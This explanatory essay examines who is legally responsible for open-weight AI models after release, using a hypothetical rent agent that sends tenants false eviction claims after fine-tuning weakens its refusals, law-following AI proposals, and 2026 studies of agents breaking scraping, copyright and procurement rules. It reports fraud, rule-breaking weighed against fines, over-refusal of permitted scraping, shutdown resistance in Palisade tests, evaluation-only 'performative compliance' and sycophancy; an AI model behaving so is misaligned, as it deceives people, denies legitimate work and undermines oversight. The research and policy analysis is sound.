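# Who Must Keep an Open-Weight AI Model Within the Law After Its Release

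## What does a developer give up by publishing a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves. In August 2025 the American company OpenAI published two open-weight models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights but, according to OpenAI, fits on a single data-centre graphics chip. Anyone with the file and such a chip can run the model without asking OpenAI for anything further.

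With the best-known AI systems, the developer (the organisation that trained the model) keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Every request passes through the developer's systems, which gives the developer a good deal of control over how the model is used.

Developers still have reasons to publish weights. A firm that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there and adapt the model to its own work. Firms usually adapt a model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Many firms also want to use a model as an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings.

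### The powers a developer loses, and those it keeps

A developer that runs its own model can monitor and moderate how people use it, patch it and, as a last resort, withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of these things with the copies other people hold.

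A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use their own copies, because their requests no longer reach it. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss that it does not receive what they send to a copy on their own machines, unless they share it or use one of OpenAI's managed hosting partners. The developer also can't moderate that use. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, close a fraudster's account, and filter out harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights too, and Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but anyone who has the model can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, but fine-tuning can remove them too.

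In April 2025, OpenAI showed how useful patching and withdrawal are by using both within a few days. It had updated GPT-4o, a closed model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company watched early use over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

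OpenAI's tests before launch had not caught the fault. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. OpenAI found the problem only after the public began using the model, but it could still act on it.

OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, at more than three million a month. If a similar fault came to light, OpenAI could post a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies would still work. The company knew this when it released the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and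 that OpenAI would then have no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. The company concluded that even then the model stayed below its threshold for high capability. That result is useful to have before a release that can't be reversed, but it doesn't show whether a modified copy would lie in a business letter.

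The developer keeps some powers. It can publish a warning, a better version, or a companion tool, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against whatever written policy the operator supplies. It can set licence terms. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows modification, redistribution and commercial use, together with a usage policy, and it provides a form for anyone to report content that breaks the policy. The developer can also take down its own download page, which can make the model much harder to get.

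But each of these powers works only if someone else cooperates or a court compels them to. A warning has to reach the person running the copy, who must then choose to follow it. A licence helps only against people the developer can find and is willing to pursue.

### An invented case: the rent letters

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a general-purpose model trained to refuse requests for help with fraud and intimidation. A modifier (anyone who changes the weights after release) finds the model's business letters too tentative and fine-tunes it on a few thousand firm, confident ones. All of these letters are lawful, but the tuning weakens the model's refusals. The modifier doesn't intend this or check for it. The modifier then posts the new version on a host (a site like Hugging Face) and describes it as more assertive.

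A property firm downloads that copy, connects it to its tenant accounts and email, and runs it as an agent instructed to collect overdue rent. The agent writes to tenants, falsely claiming that a court has ordered their eviction and that bailiffs will come on Friday unless they pay. Some of the tenants borrow money to pay, and one moves out. Nobody at the firm read the letters or told the agent to lie.

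The accident in this story is realistic. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. They also point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across borders, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

If the firm had instead used the model through the developer's own service, one tenant's complaint could have led the developer to the firm's account, and the developer could have closed it the same afternoon. But the firm has its own copy of the model, and the developer does not know that the copy exists. If a tenant traced the model back to the developer and wrote in, the developer could warn the public and improve its next release, but it could not stop the firm's agent from sending more letters.

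### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require a different sort of agent, at least where the stakes are high. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, but only within the law. A later workshop report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), defines such an agent most compactly, as one that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The rent letters fall under the second half of that definition, because an order to collect overdue rent is lawful.

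An "AI henchman" is also loyal, but it obeys the law only when breaking it wouldn't serve its principal on balance. It will often obey, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such agents to find buyers, since each law-following constraint makes it harder for principals to get what they want. They also quote an observation that people seldom tell a delegate to break the rules, but name the result they want and deliberately ignore how the delegate gets it, which is uncomfortably close to what happens at the property firm.

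An AI agent can end up breaking the law for its principal, as a henchman would, even if nobody set out to build one that does. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, so even a scrupulous principal may end up with an agent that breaks the law. An agent that did exactly what its principal intended would still break the law if the principal wanted it to. According to the 2025 article, lawfulness therefore has to be a separate aim of the design.

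O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal relies on language models' existing ability to read laws and reason about them, rather than having developers translate statutes into code, as earlier writers on the subject imagined. It gives priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), and does not seek perfect obedience to every law. Their working definition of an agent is a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as well as an expert would. The workshop report calls this definition illustrative only and expects that legislators would need a broader one.

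Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, and scholars disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. The article proposes that the law treat the agent itself as a "legal actor" with duties but not necessarily rights, and it offers several ways to avoid the problem of mental states. One of them applies almost directly to the rent letters. For the offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, it suggests that an agent follows the law if it never makes such statements when trying to get someone else's property. This test doesn't require anyone to decide what the agent "meant". The letters were false and were sent to obtain money, so the agent did not follow the law.

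In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) insist that agents exercising the government's coercive powers must be law-following. They take no strong position on private users, such as a landlord, and expect lawsuits and ordinary law enforcement to do much to keep those users within the law.

Open weights create a further difficulty for the proposal that agents be designed to follow the law. The proposal draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that a design can prevent a wrong, whereas a legal penalty only follows it. A speed bump is the standard example. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards designed into it, and in the rent case the modifier removed them by accident.

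### Four activities to which a duty could attach

Design alone may not keep a model within the law, so somebody has to answer for the result. O'Keefe and colleagues list four activities that the law could regulate, with an example rule for each. They offer these as basic options, not as a draft statute. The last column of the table below applies the rules to the rent case.

| Activity | Specimen rule | Whom it might reach in the rent case |
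|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | A "duty to take reasonable care" to ensure that it is law-following | The developer, and arguably the modifier |
| Possessing an agent | A violation "to knowingly possess an AI agent that is not law following", with exceptions | The modifier, the host, the firm and anyone else with a copy, if they knew |
| Deploying an agent | The person is "strictly liable if such AI agent is not law following" | Unclear |
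| Using an agent | Liability for anyone who "knowingly uses an AI agent that is not law following" | The firm, if it knew |

Two of the four rules apply only to someone who knows of the problem, and in the rent case nobody knows until the first complaint arrives. The modifier thinks the new version is just assertive, the host may store it among thousands of others, and the firm thinks it will have less trouble. That leaves the duty of care on developing and the strict liability on deploying. Strict liability means that a person answers for the harm however careful they were.

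Whether the rule covers the developer then depends on what counts as deploying. O'Keefe and colleagues define it in a footnote as, roughly, "making available for use by others". Read literally, this covers a developer that puts weights on a public site, as well as the modifier and the host. But the same footnote gives the example of a Person A who develops an agent and transfers it to a Person B, "who then deploys it". In that example, the transfer comes before deployment, and publishing weights looks much more like a transfer to a very large number of people than like deployment. The footnote adds that the law could confine the rule to commercial deployments, which might exclude free downloads.

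Even under the literal reading, the original developer may not be liable. The agent that the developer made available refused to threaten people, and a modified version of it wrote the letters. To hold the developer strictly liable, a court would have to treat the two as the same agent, or decide that a model was never law-following if a little harmless tuning removes its refusals.

The property firm is also hard to classify. In common usage, a deployer is a person or firm that runs a model and puts it to work, as the property firm does. Under the footnote's narrower meaning, the firm is probably only a user, because it doesn't offer the agent to anyone else. The list also has no separate entry for modifying or hosting a model, so a legislator would have to treat modifying as developing, and hosting as possessing or deploying, or add new categories.

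### Three places for the duty

In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how best to divide legal responsibility among developers, deployers, users and the AI itself. For open-weight models, there are three possible answers.

The developer could meet this duty by training the model to follow the law so thoroughly that the disposition would survive changes by someone who modifies it with good intentions. The more assertive copy would then write firm letters that were also true.

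The duty to keep the model within the law could fall on the people who use, modify or host it. Each holder of a copy gains, for that copy, the powers that the developer gives up. The property firm can read its agent's letters before they go out, correct its instructions or switch it off. The modifier could have tested the new version before posting it, and the host can take it down. It is less certain that these people have the skill to use such powers, or much reason to.

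The duty could instead apply to the decision to publish, the last moment at which the developer controls every copy. O'Keefe and colleagues think that rules which apply before any harm occurs may suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are few and can more easily bear the cost of complying. But such a rule would rely heavily on testing before release, which can miss problems. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before launch, yet was withdrawing it four days after the rollout began.

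## Can the model itself hold the duty?

People who say that a model must follow the law may mean that the law places a duty on the model, so that when the rent agent lies to a tenant, the agent itself breaks the law. Or they may mean that someone has trained the model to tend to behave lawfully. Either can be true without the other. The original model in the rent case refused requests for help with fraud, though no statute required it to. And if a legislature forbade AI agents to defraud people, the more assertive copy would still write the same letters.

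O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI agents as legal actors, which would place a duty on the agent itself. They argue separately for a duty on people to design agents that follow the law.

### What makes something a legal actor

On their account, an entity is a legal actor if the law treats some actions as the entity's own and imposes duties on it, so that a court can ask whether those actions broke them. A legal person also has rights. To show that duties can exist without rights, the authors begin with the reverse case. The law protects small children and people in comas while requiring little or nothing of them, because they can't reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. If an entity can do this, the authors argue, the law can impose duties on it without recognising any interests of the entity's own. The main historical precedent is slavery, under which the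 law gave people duties and denied them rights. The authors mention it only to reject it as a model.

O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI system could reasonably be given legal duties even if it is a tool. They agree that an ordinary knife isn't to blame for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In their view, existing AI systems already reason about legal rules and comply with them well enough to make an initial case for treating them as legal actors. The analogy is weaker for open-weight models, because users can modify the model to remove the safeguard.

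The authors also argue that if the law doesn't impose such duties, anyone who replaces a human worker with an agent will be replacing someone who owes duties to the public with something that owes none. Their example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, causing the prisoner to lose their eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the statute doesn't apply because the agent isn't a "person", and in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

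### Offences that depend on a state of mind

A court trying the rent agent for fraud would normally have to decide whether it knew the letters were false, or was reckless about it. One way to avoid this question is to consider only whether the statements were false. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to attribute knowledge and intention to an agent directly. They start from the view that an intention is, at least in large part, a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end, which a system could have whether or not it has any experiences. They then set aside the metaphysics and ask which way of attributing mental states would best protect people.

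Courts can't see into people's minds, so they infer intention from outward evidence, and they could do the same for an AI agent. A rule might treat the agent as "knowing" any information it is given while it is running. Its instructions would be good evidence of what it intended. So would the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, although that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Research into models' inner workings might one day help too. A court could weigh all of this evidence together, much as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for companies, or it could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

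At the 2025 workshop, participants discussed two views of the aim of such an inquiry. Realists want to know the subject's actual mental state, as the subject experiences it. Interpretivists attribute whatever state gives the most coherent explanation of the behaviour. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues record that participants split evenly between the two views for humans, and that most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI systems at all.

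On the interpretivist view, the rent letters are a fairly easy case. The agent had access to the tenants' accounts, and if nothing there mentioned a court order, it's natural to say that the agent had no basis for claiming there was one and did so to get money. Finding the evidence would be harder. The instructions and any written reasoning are on the property firm's machines, if the firm kept them. The modifier has the letters used in the fine-tuning, and the developer has the original training records. A court might have to obtain evidence from all three, possibly in different countries, before it could say what the agent "knew".

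### Why the duty travels with a human agent

The law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), gives a reason to think a duty on the model could suit open weights. As O'Keefe and colleagues summarise the American rules, an agent must generally obey the principal but has no duty to obey unlawful instructions. An agent's contract to do something unlawful is unenforceable, and an agent who commits a wrong on the principal's orders is personally liable for it.

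If a human rent collector had invented the court orders, the tenants could sue the collector as well as the firm, and the firm's request for the letters would be no defence. If the collector then went to work for another landlord, the same duty would apply from the first day, without the new employer arranging anything. A duty that followed a model in this way would apply to every copy, including those held by people the developer never hears of.

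Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give a practical reason for holding agents liable as well as their principals. In their example, Wal-Mart may have no way to foresee an employee's murderous rampage, but the employee knows the plan and can choose not to kill anyone. They expect the same problem with AI agents, because a user who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of delegating.

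But a human agent who changes jobs still has reasons to obey the law besides the duty itself. The collector risks losing savings, and perhaps liberty, wherever they work, and they probably also have some reluctance to lie to tenants. O'Keefe and colleagues describe these two reasons with two figures from legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. Someone with what H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" accepts the law as a guide to conduct. An AI henchman resembles the bad man, except that it has nothing of its own to lose.

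### No assets, no fear and a new owner

Arbel and colleagues think the law can influence an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent pursues goals and adjusts to obstacles. A competent agent would have a reason not to break the law if doing so would lead to a sanction that set back its goal. They have built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives.

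This works only if the model has something to lose, and a bare model owns nothing. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. The A-corp could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company and so to the owners. If the agents broke the law, the A-corp could lose the resources they need. This goes well beyond the legal actor proposal, because the A-corp would be a legal person with property rights.

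Arbel and colleagues also argue that weights in a folder can't do anything without resources, and compare them to DNA in a test tube. That is true, but whoever downloads an open-weight model usually supplies the resources. The property firm supplied the chip, the electricity, the email account and the tenants' details. Since the agent has nothing of its own, a court could hinder its rent collection only by taking something from the firm or restricting what the firm does with it, which in practice would be a sanction on the firm.

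The firm could run its agent through an A-corp, and limited liability would give it some reason to. But Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they look to legal mandates, enforced, for example, by controlling access to American markets and computing power. A mandate enforced through large data centres would miss a firm that runs a model on one chip in its own office, unless the firm came forward or someone found it.

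The new holder of a copy can also retrain it within days to stop refusing requests. An employer can't change an employee this way. A landlord, for example, can bribe or threaten a rent collector but can't remove the collector's conscience. A statute might still bind the altered copy, but the copy would face no liability and would have no remaining tendency to obey the law.

### Whether a fine-tuned copy is the same duty-holder

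To punish an agent, the law must be able to identify it. Arbel and colleagues ask which "Claude" the American company Anthropic is shaping when it trains its model of that name. It could be the base model, each fine-tuned version, or each separate conversation. They illustrate why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving.

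They would count agents by goals. A group of AI systems that behaves as if it were pursuing one coherent set of goals is one agent, whatever machines it runs on. On this view, the weights alone may not be the agent, because an agent's goals come partly from its instructions and surroundings. If the same modified file ran as a rent collector at the property firm and as a booking assistant at a hotel, these would probably be two agents.

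Fine-tuning raises the Ship of Theseus problem of whether something remains the same thing as its parts are replaced. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that receives updated weights, new instructions and a new conversation, and they concede that psychological continuity doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. The theory gives no way to tell whether the fine-tuning in the rent case made a new agent.

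Whether copies count as the same model may not matter much for the duty itself. The law forbids everyone to commit fraud, whatever their ancestry, and it could likewise forbid every copy, modified or not. Identity matters once someone wants to punish a copy or rely on its record. If a court treated all the descendants of a model as one wrongdoer, the hotel would lose its booking assistant because of the property firm's letters. If the court treated each altered file as a new model, anyone could clear a model's record with a few minutes of further training.

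Deletion is also a weak threat against a popular open-weight model, because other copies would almost always exist. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI research group, where models that already resisted being shut down did so more when told that no other copy of them existed.

### Deflection and due process

A recurring concern at the 2025 workshop was that treating AI agents as legal actors could draw attention away from the developers of AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues had answered a similar charge in their article. They argue that calling agents actors more accurately describes what developers and principals are doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that those people should have their own obligation to ensure that the agents follow the law.

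That is a fair answer in principle, and the proposal doesn't release anyone else from liability. Much would depend on how courts connected the agent's conduct with the developer's. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a suggestion that courts judge both, and that the more reasonably the AI behaved, the lower the standard of care on its developer should be. This might work fairly well with a closed model. In the rent case, a court would first have to decide whether to judge the model that the developer published or the copy that wrote the letters. The modifier and the firm would also each have a reason to blame the agent, which can't pay.

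Other participants thought the proposal didn't go far enough, because duties without any rights would be unworkable. To decide fairly whether an agent had broken the law, a court might have to give it a lawyer, an appeal and some of the defences open to human defendants. The report says this "seems correct" but that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. It isn't clear who would choose and pay the lawyer for an open-weight copy. The most likely candidate is the property firm, which might be better off if the agent lost.

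### Who stands behind entities without personality

The law already imposes duties on some things that are not legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the closest parallels in Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality) and Britain's authorised unit trusts, a form of investment fund. The Spanish entities include investment funds, pension funds and the communities of owners in blocks of flats. Such an entity has its own tax number, can hold assets separately from its members, and can be sued and fined in its own name.

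Hernandez Delgado suggests that an AI agent could be added to this group. A developer or administrator would represent it in law, and fines would come from a separate pool, such as a computing budget held in escrow. A regulator would approve the agent before deployment, as regulators approve investment funds, and "any material retraining or capability jump" could trigger a new review. This offers a workable answer to the puzzle about fine-tuned copies, since regulators could require a new approval for a modified model without deciding whether it is still the same agent.

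All of this depends on the people behind the entity. An investment fund has a manager who signs its documents, investors whose money pays its fines, and a regulator that knows it exists. A copy of an open-weight model has none of these unless its holder arranges them. The modifier in the rent case thought the new version was merely more assertive, and so wouldn't have known there was anything to report.

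Hernandez Delgado also mentions ships. Under English admiralty law, a claimant can sue the ship itself, even though it is not a legal person. But a ship is a single object that a court can seize and sell. If a court tried to sell a seized copy of a free model, any bidder could download the same model for nothing.

### What the duty could do without punishment

A law forbidding every copy of an AI agent to defraud people could still influence a model that already tends to follow the law, even if no court could punish a copy. Many statutes apply to "persons", and a model that read them carefully might conclude that they didn't apply to it. As the example of the AI warden suggests, it could sometimes be right. A duty addressed to AI agents would close that gap, but it wouldn't restrain a copy that had lost the tendency to obey.

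The rule would also give testers something definite to test for, but a model can pass the test and still be unreliable afterwards, when many open-weight copies run without oversight. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully under evaluation and stops doing so when oversight weakens.

A duty on the agent could also help make someone else liable. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a legislature might hold a developer liable if its agent was not law-following, broke one of the agent's own legal duties, and caused harm by doing so. The second condition can be met only if the agent has legal duties. Courts might also refuse to enforce a bargain that an agent obtained unlawfully.

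But a legislature can get much the same result without making the agent a legal actor. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by an adult of sound mind. Under either kind of statute, the tenants in the rent case would have to get their money from a person or a company.

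## How well do open-weight models follow the law as released?

A legal duty addressed to a model can influence it only if the model already tends to follow the law. In three studies from 2026, researchers measured that tendency by giving AI agents an ordinary office task and recording whether the agents broke a rule while doing it. In each study, they tested at least one open-weight model as its developer released it.

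### Scraping websites that forbid it

Scraping means using a program to collect the contents of web pages. Many websites forbid it in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents on 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping and 269 that do not. Each agent had a tool for fetching pages and instructions to scrape a site's landing page. On a site that prohibits scraping, an agent complied if it fetched nothing except the terms and robots.txt.

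Of the six models, only Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is clearly open-weight. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it launched Qwen3 Max as an online service. The table shows how often each agent complied on the prohibited sites under four of the study's eight prompts.

| | Plain instruction | Links to the site's rules | Full text of the rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
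|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

When the prompt included the text of the rules but no warning, GPT, Claude and Gemini each complied on more than 70% of the prohibited sites, while Qwen complied on 2.9%.

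In about 70% of the cases where an agent gave a reason for scraping a prohibited site, it had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. An agent that does this misses most of the bans in this test, because 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites forbid scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5% of cases, the agent had misread the terms as allowing scraping. Most of these agents seem to have misunderstood the rules rather than decided to defy them.

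The test with links may have been harder than it looks. The fetching tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, whereas the researchers pasted in up to 100,000 characters of a site's terms. Some links were also wrong. In one example from Imperial and colleagues, the link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling, and Claude said it couldn't check the real terms but scraped the site anyway.

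Courts enforce website terms differently from place to place, and Imperial and colleagues don't claim that any particular scrape was unlawful.

For comparison, 180 people each decided whether to scrape 15 sites. The study's abstract describes their compliance as "comparable" to that of the agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 48.9% for people and almost zero for agents given the plain instruction. But people chose between two buttons, one of which said not to scrape, and seeing that option may have made them suspect a problem, whereas the agents only received an order.

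### Refusing lawful work

An agent could comply perfectly by refusing every request, so Imperial and colleagues also measured over-refusal, or how often an agent declined to scrape a site that allowed it. Claude's 99.7% compliance when told to ignore the rules is much less impressive because it also refused 98.5% of the permitted sites under that prompt. It apparently reacted to the words "ignore the terms" regardless of what the terms were. When the prompt included the text of the rules, it over-refused on about 7–8% of the permitted sites. Kimi rarely over-refused even when told to ignore the rules, but it also scraped most of the prohibited sites. People were more cautious than most of the agents, turning down 38.9% of the permitted sites under the plain instruction.

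*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that the chatbots it tested usually refused to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. Across 18 model configurations, including the open Qwen 3.5, GLM 5 and Nemotron 3 families, the models declined 75.4% of the requests written for the study, and 59.6% of those that needed no independently dangerous information. In more than half of the refusals, the model had discussed whether the rule deserved obedience before declining.

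Some of these refusals are correct for a law-following AI, because a bad law is still a law and an agent that decided for itself which laws to obey would be hard to rely on. But many of the rules in the study came from landlords, clubs or employers and may have had no legal force.

In both studies, models often refused when a user talked openly about getting round a rule. In the scraping study, most of them readily broke rules when nobody mentioned any. The property firm in the rent case never asked for fraud, so a model that refuses only in response to such wording might never have refused.

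### Choosing pictures with and without a licence

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared seven closed models with four open ones: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3VL and DeepSeek-VL. Acting as agents, the models had to choose a picture for a commercial web page, merchandise or an investor pitch. They chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from a commercial picture library.

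The researchers matched the photographs for subject and quality and left out any with visible watermarks. To tell them apart, an agent had to read the copyright notice in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. A lawful choice was always available. Each model did each task 240 times under each of four prompts. The table gives the range of violation rates across models and tasks.

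| Prompt | Seven closed models | Four open models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37.9–44.2% | 44.6–50.4% | 33.3–40.0% |
| Respect copyright | 9.6–17.5% | 18.3–25.0% | 0–6.6% |
| Hurried | 40.0–47.5% | 47.5–55.0% | 33.3–38.5% |
| Hurried, and don't worry about licences | 19.6–37.5% | 51.7–66.7% | 46.2–50.0% |

When the user dismissed licensing, every closed model violated copyright less often than under the neutral prompt, while every open model and the people in the study did so more often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences, even a dismissive one, may have led the closed models to check. The open models may instead have prioritised the user's wishes.

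Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent choosing at random would break the rule about half the time. Under the neutral prompt, Llama 4 Scout broke it at almost exactly that rate. When told not to worry about licences, it chose a copyrighted picture in about two thirds of runs. Putting the user's wishes first doesn't explain this, because an agent that ignored licences should still have picked a free picture half the time.

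The researchers read 100 violations by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Qwen-3VL. In about 45%, the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25%, it had seen the copyright notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that a file in the project folder must already be licensed. Only about 10% were clear cases of putting the user's instruction ahead of the law. Violations dropped under the "respect copyright" prompt, which shows that the agents could mostly follow the rule when asked, but they often didn't check unprompted.

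### Buying toner under an environmental rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models, most of them open, as a purchasing chatbot in a simulated company. They asked the chatbot to choose a supplier of printer toner. Two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three without one charged about $3,000 and delivered faster. The chatbot's standing instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, and complying with it meant choosing a certified supplier.

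Ten of the models are open: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 4.7 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are closed.

The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine. Across all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM to 89.5% for gpt-oss-120b, both open models. Both closed models were in the bottom four. Neither the models' scores on standard safety benchmarks nor their developers' descriptions of how they had trained them predicted how well the models complied.

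The 46-point figure probably overstates the differences in willingness to obey the law. In one of the three wordings, the rule was "not mandatory", so choosing a cheap supplier was hardly a violation. Another mentioned the regulation without explicitly stating what it required. Under the only wording that plainly required certified suppliers, the averages range from roughly 77% to 100%.

Even with that plain wording, mentioning a small fine reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini and from 100% to 48% for the open Gemma, while gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. The fine was $2,400, the same as the price gap between the cheapest certified supplier and the cheapest uncertified one. Since the models were also told that an audit was unlikely, breaking the rule would cost less on average than obeying it. Gemini and Gemma behaved like the "AI henchman" of the law-following AI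 proposal, which obeys the law only when doing so is advantageous.

Urgency was a weakness in more of the models. In one version, the instructions mentioned the regulation and a small fine but didn't plainly require certification, and the employee added that the certified suppliers would take too long. Compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. With the same instruction, gpt-oss-120b reached only 45%, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Gemma stayed at zero.

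### Does openness make the difference?

The copyright study found a gap in favour of closed models, but the purchasing study did not. An earlier test, *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), also had mixed results. It gave seven models harmless-sounding requests that they could carry out lawfully or in breach of EU law, in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. The closed Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, at 55.3%, but the small open model Qwen3 8B was close behind at 52.7%, ahead of the closed GPT-4.1. A larger Qwen model came last, at 38.1%.

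Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it behaves. If open models do worse on a test, the likely causes are their training, size and release date. Providers of closed models may also add filters that published weights lack. Age alone doesn't explain the copyright result, because GPT-4o, the oldest closed model in that study, violated copyright less often than any of the open models when the user dismissed licensing.

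These results also come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Moonshot has already followed Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K3, which The Batch covers in *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. The older models remain in use wherever people have kept copies, so the results still describe some working agents.

The three 2026 studies also cover only narrow areas of law, namely website terms, American copyright and one purchasing rule. None tested whether an agent would lie to get money, as happened in the rent case. A model that is careless about picture licences might still be quite reliable at avoiding fraud, since developers train models specifically not to help with it.

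### Law that changes after release

Even a model trained to always obey the law needs information about what the law is. Training fixes the information in a model's weights, so a copy of gpt-oss-120b downloaded in August 2025 contains the same legal information today as it did then.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) studied this problem with 312 questions about German statutes. In one example, which could easily arise at a property firm, a landlord ends a lease and the tenant objects by email in February 2025 on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, the objection needed a handwritten signature, so the landlord could have rejected the email. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. An agent with no tendency to deceive would still tell the tenant that a valid objection was void if it relied on the old rule.

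Prior and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about amendments that came into force after their training data ended. When the models answered from memory, their performance dropped severely. Both models are closed, but an open model's training data also ends before later amendments. The provider of a closed model can update its service with a newer model, while the holder of an open-weight copy has to replace it or supply the missing law.

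A model can fail to learn a law properly even when the law is older than its training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI services on Indian contract law. They scored 80–100% on questions about long-settled matters such as offers and consent, but 50–70% on ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the wrong answers tended to give the law as it stood before the amendment. This may be because older rulings and commentary outnumber newer ones in the training data.

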